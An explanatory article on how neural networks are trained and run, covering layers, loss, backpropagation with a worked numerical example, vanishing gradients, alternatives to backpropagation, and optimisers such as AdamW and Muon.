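# Training and inference in neural networks, and why deployed models fall short of their test results

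## What is a neural network, and how does training differ from inference?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. What it returns depends on a large set of adjustable numbers inside it, called weights or parameters. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a probability for each animal that the photograph could show. No programmer writes the rule that connects the two. Developers instead gather many examples for which they have the right output, and a program adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs match most of those examples. That stage is training. Running the finished network on new inputs, for which nobody has supplied an answer, is inference. (Statisticians use the same word for drawing conclusions about a population from a sample. Engineers who work with neural networks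 usually mean only the running of the network.)

Training and inference often happen on different machines, months apart, with inputs from different sources. Developers estimate how well a network will do in use by testing it on examples kept out of training. This estimate can be too high, partly because of how the network works and partly because of an assumption behind the test.

### Units and layers

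A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a number called the bias, which shifts the total up or down. It then applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the total to produce its output. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) work through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87. Their activation function is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. For 0.87 it gives 0.70. Training adjusts the bias in the same way as the weights, so the term "weights" usually covers both.

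Most hidden units now use a simpler function than the sigmoid, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* says ReLU is popular mainly because it makes training easier. Training depends on slopes, and the sigmoid curve is almost flat for large positive and negative inputs.

A layer is a group of units that work side by side on the same inputs. If x is the list of inputs, b the list of biases, and W a grid of weights with one row for each unit, then the whole layer computes

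h = f(Wx + b)

where f is the activation function, applied to each entry separately, and h is the list of outputs. A layer with 100 inputs and 50 units therefore has 5,000 weights and 50 biases. In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, h becomes the input of the next layer, and so on to the end. The number of layers is the depth of the network, as the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines it, and "deep learning" takes its name from that. The last layer is the output layer and the ones before it are hidden layers. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe hidden units as those whose desired states the task does not specify. The training data contain the inputs and the correct outputs, but no correct values for anything in between.

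A network that assigns each input to one of several categories usually ends with a function called softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become the probabilities 0.055, 0.090, 0.0067, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.010.

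### What a hidden layer adds

The exclusive-or function, or XOR, shows why hidden layters matter. It takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single unit that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise, cannot compute it. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so b cannot be positive. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both above zero, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Subtracting b, which is zero or negative, cannot lower that sum, so w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero. The unit therefore gives 1 for the input (1, 1), where XOR requires 0, whatever the weights. On a graph, a single unit can only separate inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates the inputs for which XOR is 1 from those for which it is 0.

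Two hidden ReLU units are enough to solve the problem. In the solution that Jurafsky and Martin present, the first computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the second computes h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is h₁ − 2h₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit counts the inputs that are on. The second rises above zero only when both are on, and the output layer uses it to cancel the count in that case. The two inputs that should give 1, 01 and 10, now have the same values of h₁ and h₂, so they become a single point that a straight line can separate from the other two. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) explain in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without hidden units tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, whereas XOR requires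 the same output for 00 and 11, which differ in both digits. They also point out that adding a third input that equals 1 only when the first two both do removes the problem. A hidden unit can compute that feature from the original inputs, so nobody has to think of it beforehand.

The activation function is essential because, without it, any number of layers reduces to one. For example, a second layer applied directly to a first gives W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which multiplies out to (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), a single layer with different weights and biases.

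With enough hidden units, suitable weights exist for any mapping from input patterns to output patterns, a point that Rumelhart and colleagues credit to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 analysis. However, knowing that such weights exist does not provide a method for finding them (the XOR weights above came from a textbook) or determine what the network will return for inputs outside the given patterns.

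Much of the field's history is the search for that method. The lecture slides *Neural Networks* (Minneker, 2026) describe Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron as the first neural design that could learn. It learned from labelled examples, using a rule that changed the weights according to the error. The rule did not extend to hidden layers, and in 1969 Minsky and Papert showed the severe limits of networks without them. In 1986 Rumelhart and colleagues published backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to compute how a small change in each weight would alter the error. They noted that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants. In the 1990s banks used networks from LeCun's group to read the digits on cheques. Image recognition on a much larger scale followed in the ImageNet competition, where an answer counted as wrong if the right category was not among a system's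 five best guesses. The textbook chapter *Neural Computation* gives error rates of about 25.8% for traditional methods in 2011, 15.3% for the neural network AlexNet in 2012 and 3.6% for another network, ResNet, in 2015, compared with an estimated 5.1% for people. The transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, became the basis of the large language models that now answer questions and write code.

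### Labels and loss

All of these systems needed labelled examples. A labelled example pairs an input with the output that the training data give as correct, which is called the label. People often supply the labels. For example, a radiologist marks a scan as showing a tumour or not, and the label records that radiologist's opinion, with which a colleague might disagree. In other cases, the label comes from what happens later. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will return within thirty days can check its old discharge records to see who did. Such labels involve less judgement, but they take time to arrive, and the hospital may have changed its practice in the meantime.

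Language models get most of their labels from the text itself. A token, the unit of text that such a model reads and produces, is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the task is to predict the next token. Raschka's *Next-token prediction* illustrates this with a five-token passage, in which the first four tokens are the inputs and the second to the fifth are the labels for those four positions. Because no one has to annotate the text, developers can train on more of it than any workforce could label. Stack Overflow's *How self-supervised language revolutionized natural language processing and gen AI* (2025) describes a variant in which the program hides some of the tokens in a sentence and the model fills them in. In both cases, the "correct" token is the one the writer wrote, even if the passage states a falsehood. A later stage, post-training,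 uses example answers and rewards to shape how the model behaves.

Training also needs a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. This number is the loss. For networks that output probabilities the usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one example is

L = −ln p(correct label)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label and ln is the natural logarithm. In the softmax example above, the loss is 0.30 if the fifth category, with probability 0.74, is the correct one. If the correct category is the fourth, with probability 0.10, the loss is 2.30, and for the third, with 0.0067, it is about 5.0. A perfect answer with probability 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero. A confident mistake is therefore far more expensive than a hesitant one. Training aims to reduce the average of this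 number over all the examples.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's top choice is right, while loss depends on the probability the model assigned to the right answer. In a choice between two categories, a correct answer with probability 0.51 counts as much toward accuracy as one with probability 0.99, but the loss is 0.67 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Developers generally train on the loss because it responds to small changes in the weights, and then report accuracy because users can understand it.

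### The assumption behind a test

A low loss on the training examples is of little interest if the network can only reproduce their labels. It also has to generalise, which means performing well on examples that were not used in training. One experiment in the 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues could not test generalisation, because the training set contained every possible input. The network had to detect whether a row of six zeros and ones was symmetrical about its middle. Only 64 such rows exist, and the researchers trained the network on all of them, in 1,425 sweeps through the set.

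The second experiment used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to name the relative. The trees contained 104 such facts. The researchers trained the network on 100 of them, and it also got the other four right. Its hidden units suggest why. One responded mainly to whether a person was English or Italian, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input had a separate unit for each person and did not explicitly encode any of these features. Four cases are a very small test, so a network that was right 70% of the time would still pass all four about one time in four. But the four facts came from the same two families as the 100 training facts, so whatever regularities the network had learned in training also applied to them.

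Most testing relies on the assumption that the training examples, test examples and future cases are all independent draws from one distribution, a fixed mix of inputs and labels in which each combination has its own probability. If this assumption holds, and the developers kept the test set out of training and every design choice, then accuracy on the test set is a fair estimate of accuracy in use, and the two differ only by chance. This difference tends to be smaller with a larger test set.

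An ordinary test cannot check the assumption that the data a network receives in use will resemble its training data. If a team photographs road signs over one dry summer, shuffles the pictures, and sets a fifth of them aside for testing, the network may get an excellent score. But every test picture, like the training pictures, shows a sign in dry summer weather, so the score gives no information about how the network will perform in snow. A difference between the mix of data in training and the mix in use is called distribution shift. The harm it does varies, and some networks cope with a good deal of it.

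### Training and inference side by side

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| What the computer calculates | Outputs for labelled examples, the loss, and the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes) | Outputs for a new input |
| What changes | The weights, over and over | The temporary values inside the layers; the weights stay the same |
| What the computer stores | The weights, the gradient, and each layer's outputs until the gradient is ready | The weights, and intermediate results for as long as later steps need them |
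| Who does it, and when | The developer, before release, for anything from minutes to months | A user's device or a company's servers, whenever a request arrives |
| The correct answer | Present, as the label | Usually unknown at the time |

Inference runs only one part of training, the forward pass. The first layer computes h = f(Wx + b), and each later layer takes the previous layer's result as its input, until the last layer produces the output. For a small network that reads a handwritten digit from an image of 28 by 28 pixels, *Neural Computation* counts 109,184 multiplications, each followed by an addition. This matches a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and ten outputs, since 784 × 128 + 128 × 64 + 64 × 10 = 109,184. Training runs the same forward pass for every example, then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient. The backward pass adds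 arithmetic for each example, and it needs more memory because it uses the outputs that each layer produced in the forward pass.

Training produces what is essentially a file of numbers, the network's weights. The developer copies this file to wherever the network will run, and from then on the weights normally stay fixed. A deployed network does not learn from the inputs it processes. If a doctor corrects the network's misreading of a scan, the weights do not change, and the same scan will get the same reading the next day. There are exceptions, such as some spam filters that keep training as new mail arrives, but someone has to build in that updating. More commonly, the developer collects new examples, trains the network again, and releases a new set of weights.

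Language models can seem to learn during a conversation because they respond to what a user has just told them. If a user writes that a meeting has moved to Thursday and later asks when it is, the model will probably answer Thursday. The earlier message is still in the context, the text that the model receives as input each time it produces a token. In the formula for a layer, x has changed while W and b have not. A new conversation without that message uses the same weights, so the model has no information about the meeting. Some chat services carry facts between conversations, typically by saving notes as text and inserting them into the context later. A company may also use stored conversations to train a later model, but they can affect the weights only during that training.

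## How does an error at the output change the hidden layers?

Training data contain no correct values for hidden units. If a network gives a scan labelled "tumour" a 0.5 probability of showing a tumour, the output was too low, but the label does not directly show which hidden units should have been higher or lower, or by how much. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

Backpropagation computes the gradient, which is made up of the derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, exactly and from one forward pass and one backward pass. A program could instead approximate each derivative by raising one weight by a tiny amount, running the network again and dividing the change in the loss by the change in the weight. This would take a separate run for every weight. Even the small network that reads handwritten digits has 109,184 weights, so it would have to run more than 109,000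 times to update its weights once for one image.

### The chain rule with one hidden layer

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus. If b changes three times as fast as a, and c changes twice as fast as b, then c changes six times as fast as a. If a affects c by several routes, the total rate is the sum of the rates along each route.

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU hidden units, one sigmoid output and no biases. For each hidden unit j it computes

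a_j = w_j1 x₁ + w_j2 x₂ and h_j = ReLU(a_j)

and then, for the output,

z = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where p is the probability of label 1. If the label is 1, the loss is L = −ln p.

The calculation starts at the loss and works backwards. The loss changes with p at the rate −1/p, and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), which is the slope of the sigmoid. Multiplying the two gives

∂L/∂z = −(1/p) × p(1 − p) = p − 1.

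If the label is 0, the loss is −ln(1 − p) and the same steps give p. Both results fit the formula δ = p − y, where y is the label and δ is the output error.

The formula is this simple because the slope of the sigmoid cancels a factor in the derivative of the cross-entropy loss. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues used a different loss, half the squared difference between output and label. The slope doesn't cancel with that loss, so the error is (p − y)p(1 − p). For an output of 0.01 where the label is 1, cross-entropy gives an error of −0.99 and the squared loss gives −0.0098. A confidently wrong output would therefore get almost no correction under the squared loss.

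The next step back reaches the output weights and the hidden units. Since z contains the product v_j h_j, it changes with v_j at the rate h_j, so

∂L/∂v_j = δ h_j.

It also changes with h_j at the rate v_j, so the loss changes with h_j at the rate δ v_j. In other words, a hidden unit's share of the error is the output error multiplied by the weight that connects the unit to the output. The activation function then contributes its own slope, which for ReLU is 1 when a_j is positive and 0 when it is negative:

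δ_j = δ v_j f′(a_j).

Finally, a_j contains w_ji x_i, so the derivative for a hidden weight is

∂L/∂w_ji = δ_j x_i.

The derivatives for both layers have the same form. Each is the error at the unit where a connection ends, multiplied by the value of the unit where it starts.

### A worked update

Let the inputs be 1 and 2, and the label 1. The first hidden unit has weights 0.5 and 0.25, the second has weights −0.5 and 0.5, and the output weights are 1 and −2. The forward pass gives

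- h₁ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1
- h₂ = −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5
- z = 1 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so p = 0.5 and L = −ln 0.5 = 0.693.

The output error is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Both hidden totals are positive, so both ReLU slopes are 1. The errors passed back are therefore −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 for the first hidden unit and −0.5 × −2 = +1 for the second. The program then multiplies each weight's derivative by the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses (here 0.05), and subtracts the result from the weight.

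| Connection | Weight before | Derivative of the loss | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden unit 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.525 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 1 | 0.25 | −1 | 0.30 |
| Input 1 to hidden unit 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.55 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Hidden unit 1 to output | 1 | −0.5 | 1.025 |
| Hidden unit 2 to output | −2 | −0.25 | −1.9875 |

Changing one weight at a time and recomputing the loss confirms the entries. For example, raising the fourth weight from 0.5 to 0.501 raises the loss from 0.69315 to 0.69515, a rate of 2.

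With the new weights, the same inputs give hidden values of 1.125 and 0.25, an output of about 0.658 and a loss of about 0.418. The output needed to rise, so the first hidden unit, which has a positive output weight, went up, and the second, which has a negative one, went down. The second unit's error is twice as large in magnitude as the first's because its output weight is twice as large in magnitude. Within each unit, the weight on the second input changed twice as much as the weight on the first because the second input was 2 and the first was 1. If the label had been 0, the output error would have been +0.5 and every change would have been in the opposite direction.

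Most of the improvement came from the hidden layer. Changing only the two output weights would have raised the output from 0.5 to 0.508, and changing only the four hidden weights would have raised it to 0.651.

A training program usually averages the gradient over a group of examples before it changes the weights, and it often uses a more elaborate update than subtracting a multiple of the gradient.

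### The rule for any number of layers

In a deeper network, a hidden unit affects the loss through every unit in the next layer. Its error is therefore a sum, with one term for each of those routes. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, set out the procedure for a network whose layers run from 1 to L. In the forward pass, layer l computes

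a_l = W_l h_(l−1) + b_l and h_l = f(a_l).

In the backward pass, the error at each hidden layer comes from the error at the layer after it:

δ_l = (W_(l+1)ᵀ δ_(l+1)) ⊙ f′(a_l)

and the derivatives for the weights are

∂L/∂W_l = δ_l h_(l−1)ᵀ.

The symbol ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a grid, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forward pass uses W_(l+1) to carry values from layer l to layer l + 1, and the backward pass uses W_(l+1)ᵀ to carry errors from layer l + 1 back to layer l. The derivative for a bias is δ_l, because a bias acts like a weight on an input that is always 1.

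For softmax with cross-entropy, the error at the last layer is the probability minus the label, with one entry for each category. The label is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. If the correct category has a probability of 0.74 and another has 0.10, their entries are −0.26 and +0.10, so the update raises the score of the first and lowers the score of the second.

### The cost and memory of the backward pass

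One backward pass is enough for all the weights because their routes to the loss overlap. Every weight in the first layer, for example, affects the loss through the second layer, the third and so on. Trial and error repeats the calculation for those later layers each time it tests a weight, whereas backpropagation works through them once and stores a δ for each unit, which every weight leading into that unit can use.

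For a single example, the forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication. The backward pass needs two per weight, one to pass the error back through it and one to compute its derivative. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as many multiplications as the forward pass, and a full training step takes about three times as many as inference on the same input. The ratio of backward to forward multiplications is lower in a shallow network, because the first layer doesn't have to pass the error back to the inputs and so needs only one multiplication per weight. In the digit-reading network, the first layer holds 92% of the weights, so the ratio is only about 1.08. In a network with dozens of layers of similar width, it is close to two.

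Memory is often the tighter limit. The derivative for W_l contains h_(l−1), the output of the previous layer, so the program has to store the outputs of every layer, called activations, from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. When Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter language model for *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, activations took up 27.7 of the 29.2 gibibytes of peak memory use.

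Developers can save memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, but this makes training slower. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *SOLO*, using a language model with 96 layers and 1.2 billion parameters spread over eight processors. Recomputing cut the peak activation memory on the most heavily loaded processor from 17.4 to 2.1 gigabytes and slowed training to three quarters of its former speed. The slowdown is about what one would expect from the number of multiplications, since recomputing adds a second forward pass and raises the work per step from three units to four.

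### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The backward rule multiplies the error by another set of weights and slopes at every layer. In a network with only one unit per layer, the error that reaches the first layer is the output error times a product of single numbers, one for each layer in between. Even factors fairly close to 1 build up quickly:

| Factor at each layer | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
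|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00000095 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 640 million |

The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so the first row shows the best case for a chain of sigmoid units with weights of 1. The early layers' weights barely change from their random starting values, and the later layers have to learn from the largely random features that result. This is the vanishing gradient problem, which Sepp Hochreiter identified in his 1991 thesis. The opposite problem is the exploding gradient, where one update can move the early weights far from any useful value, or the numbers can grow too large for the computer to represent.

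Recurrent networks, which process a sequence by applying the same weights at every step, are especially prone to vanishing and exploding gradients. Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out that such a network is equivalent to a layered one with a layer for each step, so reading a 500-word passage one word at a time is equivalent to using 500 layers. Because the weights are the same at every step, factors above and below 1 are less likely to cancel out.

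Four design changes have made much deeper networks practical. The first is ReLU, whose slope is exactly 1 for any positive total, so an active unit passes the error back without shrinking it, but an inactive unit passes back nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the second hidden unit in the worked example would have ended with a total of −2. Its output and slope would both be zero, so this training example could no longer change the unit's weights. A unit that is inactive for every example stops learning.

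Careful initialisation sets the starting weights so that the typical factor is close to 1. A unit's error is a weighted sum of the errors of the n units it feeds into. If the weights are random with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, this sum is typically s√n times the size of one of those errors. ReLU switches off about half the units, which reduces the typical size by a further factor of √2. Setting s to √(2/n) therefore makes the whole factor 1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.14 for a layer of 100 units. The weights also have to differ from one another. If two hidden units started with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive the same error, make the same changes and remain identical. Rumelhart and colleagues started from small random weights for this reason.

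Initialisation only sets the weights at the start of training, and they drift afterwards. Normalisation keeps the scale of a layer's values under control throughout training. It subtracts the mean from the values and divides by their standard deviation, calculated either across a group of examples or across the units of the layer. It usually then scales and shifts the result by amounts learned in training. If every weight leading into a normalised layer doubled, the division would cancel the doubling, so the layer's output and the error it passes back would stay the same.

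Residual connections add a layer's input h to its output F(h), so the next layer receives h + F(h). ResNet is named after them, and transformers also use them. The derivative of h + F(h) is 1 + F′(h), and the 1 gives the error a direct path back along which it does not shrink. If F′ is 0.01 in each of 50 layers, the error grows by a factor of 1.6 on the way back, whereas without the residual connections it would shrink by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. The error can still grow too large. If F′ is 0.1, each layer multiplies the error by 1.1, which comes to a factor of 117 over 50 layers, so designers normally combine residual connections with normalisation. Many also scale the gradient down when its overall size exceeds a set limit. This protects against exploding gradients but does not restore a gradient that has already vanished.

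### What backpropagation does not guarantee

The gradient describes how the loss responds to very small changes around the current weights. In the worked example, the predicted fall in loss was 0.328, but the actual fall was 0.275 because the slopes changed as the weights moved. With a learning rate of 0.5, the predicted fall would be 3.28, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.693 and cannot go below zero. A gradient descent step is sure to reduce the loss only if the step is small enough.

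Following the gradient can also lead to a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error although much better weights exist further away. Rumelhart and colleagues called this the most obvious drawback of their procedure, but reported that their networks very rarely got stuck in poor local minima, and only when a network had just enough connections for its task. They suggested that extra connections add dimensions to the space of possible weights, and that these dimensions provide ways around the barriers to better weights. They based this on experience with small tasks and did not prove it. Developers of large networks today can likewise see that the loss is low, but not whether a much lower one was possible.

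Backpropagation does not guarantee that a hidden unit will represent anything a person would recognise, because a unit's error depends only on how the unit affects the loss. In the network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained to detect symmetrical rows of six digits, each of the two hidden units ended up with weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 on one side of the middle, and the same weights with the opposite sign on the other. Only a symmetrical row therefore cancels to zero, because each of the eight possible patterns on one side produces a different sum. The researchers had not specified this scheme and worked it out afterwards. In the family-tree network, whose hidden units encoded nationality and generation, they had shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the result easier to interpret. Neither network had more than a few dozen units in any layer. A larger network can reach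 the same loss in many more ways, including some that rely on features that will fail in use.

### The search for alternatives

Rumelhart and colleagues did not think backpropagation was a plausible model of how brains learn, and they suggested looking for methods that were. One objection is that the backward pass needs an exact copy of the forward weights, and neuroscientists know of no mechanism that would give the brain one. Engineers also have reasons to look for a replacement, because no layer can update until the error has come back through all the layers after it, and the activations take up memory in the meantime.

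Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each hidden layer through a grid of fixed random numbers. In the worked example, random numbers such as 0.4 and −0.3 would replace the output weights 1 and −2 in the backward pass only. The hidden errors would then be −0.2 and +0.15, which are the wrong size but have the right signs. Other random numbers could give the wrong signs at first, but learning can still succeed if the forward weights come to roughly agree with the random ones during training. The method works much less well in large networks. Lin and colleagues report that a 32-layer ResNet trained this way reaches 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.2% for backpropagation. Their own version replaces the random numbers with a small network at each layer that learns to predict the label from that layer's output, and it reaches 61.3%. Even this test used some backpropagation,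 because they divided the network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside each.

Some methods do better on images. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveyed the best published results. Weight Mirror, which learns a separate set of backward weights that imitate the forward ones, came within half a percentage point of backpropagation on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet, but it still sends an error back from layer to layer. The survey found no method without such a signal that equalled backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a GPT-type language model. Forward-Forward, in which each layer learns from its own score, reached at best 26.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for a standard ResNet trained by backpropagation.

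Evolution strategies need no backward pass. The program makes many randomly altered copies of the weights, measures how well each performs, and moves the weights towards the alterations that did best. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used up to 1,048,576 altered copies to train a small language model that computes only with whole numbers. The model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, lower than the 3.58 of a transformer trained by backpropagation. But the two networks had different designs, and the transformer was trained with the simplest form of gradient descent, so the comparison does not show that evolution strategies are better for training a given network. A clearer advantage of evolution strategies is that they work where derivatives do not exist.

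For language models of more than a few hundred million parameters, the alternative that comes closest to full backpropagation is local learning, which uses backpropagation only within separate blocks of the network. The developer gives each block a temporary output layer that predicts the next token. Each block learns from its own loss, and no error passes between blocks. Moon and colleagues tested this on models with 125 and 400 million parameters. At the larger size, the best version with two blocks had a loss 0.027 higher than backpropagation's 2.418, so it gave the correct token about 2.7% less probability on average. With four blocks, the smallest gap was 0.062. The later blocks hardly improved on the first block's predictions, apparently because the first block learned to predict the next token by itself and produced few features that the others could use. Moon and colleagues trained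 each version only once, so small differences between versions could be chance.

Yin and colleagues addressed this weakness by having all the blocks share a copy of the final output layer, and they trained models of up to 2 billion parameters. At that size, perplexity (e to the power of the average loss, so lower is better) was 20.93 for backpropagation, 21.57 for two blocks and 22.21 for four. Average accuracy on six language tasks was 46.1%, 45.8% and 45.3% respectively. Encouragingly, the relative gap in perplexity was smaller for the larger models, but these models were trained on 15 billion tokens, or about 7.5 per parameter for the largest. Moon and colleagues used 20 per parameter, a common estimate of the best ratio for a given amount of computing. On the 96-layer model spread over eight processors, local learning ran up to 1.44 times as fast as the best backpropagation schedule in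 the comparison. On 24-layer models split in the same way, with equal numbers of examples processed at a time, it ran at only 0.72 to 0.91 times the speed of the standard schedule, because the temporary output layers took up a larger share of the work.

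## How is a network trained on a very large dataset?

Training aims to reduce the average loss over all the training examples, and the gradient of that loss is also an average over all of them. A language model may have trillions of tokens of training text, and computing the exact gradient would mean running all of it through the network for each small change to the weights. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient from a small random sample of examples, called a mini-batch or batch, updates the weights, and repeats with another sample.

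### Mini-batches and epochs

If ℓ_i is the loss on example i and ∇ℓ_i its gradient, a batch of B examples gives the estimate

g = (∇ℓ_1 + … + ∇ℓ_B) / B.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible batches equals the gradient for the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has four examples, and the derivatives of their losses with respect to one weight are 2, 4, −1 and 3, with an average of 2. The six possible batches of two examples give estimates of 3, 0.5, 2.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 1, which also average 2. But no single batch gives exactly 2, and the largest estimate is seven times the smallest.

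This noise falls slowly as the batch grows. If the derivative has a standard deviation of σ across examples, the estimate from B independent draws has a standard deviation of σ/√B. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 therefore takes 100 times as much arithmetic per step but only reduces the noise to a tenth. For the same amount of arithmetic, many noisy steps usually make more progress than one accurate step does. However, large batches have a practical advantage because developers can split them across thousands of processors working at once.

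The formula also assumes the draws are random. If similar examples tend to land in the same batch, the estimate is noisier. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives imperfect shuffling as one of two likely reasons earlier tests of a method called Sophia used such a low learning rate.

A program usually shuffles the dataset and works through it batch by batch. One complete pass is called an epoch. With 60,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch takes 600 steps, and small classifiers often train for dozens of epochs. Language models train for far fewer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that in OLMo 2, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the 7-billion-weight version trained for one epoch of 4 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-weight version for 1.5 epochs. For its successor, Olmo 3, the list of saved versions in *Tracing Morphology,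 Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) shows that the first stage of training ended at step 1,413,814. With 4,194,304 tokens in each batch, as in the 7-billion-weight model, this comes to 5.93 trillion tokens, or one epoch.

### From plain descent to AdamW

The rule that turns the gradient into a change in the weights is the optimiser. Plain gradient descent, which the worked example of backpropagation used, is

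w ← w − ηg

where η is the learning rate and the arrow means that the new value replaces the old one. Its weakness is that one learning rate has to suit every weight. If the loss is steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, a rate low enough to be safe in the steep direction makes very slow progress in the flat one.

Momentum adds up past gradients and lets older ones fade:

m ← βm + g

w ← w − ηm

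With β = 0.9, a gradient that stays the same from step to step builds up to ten times its size, while one that changes sign at every step shrinks to about half. The weights therefore move faster in directions where the gradient is consistent across batches, and much of the noise cancels out. Rumelhart and colleagues already used momentum in 1986.

AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, also gives each weight its own step size. For each weight it stores a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square:

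m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η( m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λw )

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so AdamW corrects them at step t with m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The small number ε prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient is 0.02 at every step, then m̂ = 0.02, √v̂ = 0.02, and their ratio is 1. A weight with a steady gradient of 20 has the same ratio, so both weights move by η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ is close to zero and the weight hardly moves.

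The last term, λw, is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step unless the gradient offsets the shrinkage. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.003%, but over 100,000 steps it would remove 95% of a weight that had no effect on the loss. Weight decay discourages large weights that the data do not support. It also keeps the steps effective in networks with normalisation, where a step of fixed size would change a layer's output less and less if the weights kept growing.

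### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats a grid of weights as a whole, whereas AdamW treats it as a list of unrelated numbers. Any grid M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where V holds a set of perpendicular input directions, U the matching output directions, and Σ the strength of each pair. Muon computes the momentum for a layer's weights, sets all the strengths in that momentum grid to 1, and uses the result, UVᵀ, as the update.

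Suppose the momentum for a layer with two inputs and two outputs is a matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It has strength 9 in the direction where both inputs rise by the same amount, and strength 1 in the direction where one rises as much as the other falls. If the gradients are steady, AdamW scales every entry to 1. Its update then has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which have no effect in the weaker direction because the opposite changes cancel. Muon's update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it has strength 1 in both directions.

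Muon needs only one stored number per weight, compared with two for AdamW, but it has to carry out several multiplications of whole grids at each step. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) points out that this is awkward when a grid is spread over many processors. Muon also works only on grids, so developers normally use AdamW for biases and other lists. SOAP, a related method, runs AdamW in rotated coordinates, as *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) explains. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) compares the three on a language model with 760 million weights:

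| Optimiser | Loss on held-out text | Optimiser memory (AdamW = 1) | Time per step (AdamW = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.847 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.806 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| SOAP | 2.791 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Other comparisons also found that networks trained with Muon learn more from the same data. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five published improvements on small language models, and Muon was among the three with the largest gains. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared 20 pairs of small networks, with both networks in a pair starting from the same weights, and the one trained with Muon had the lower test loss in every pair.

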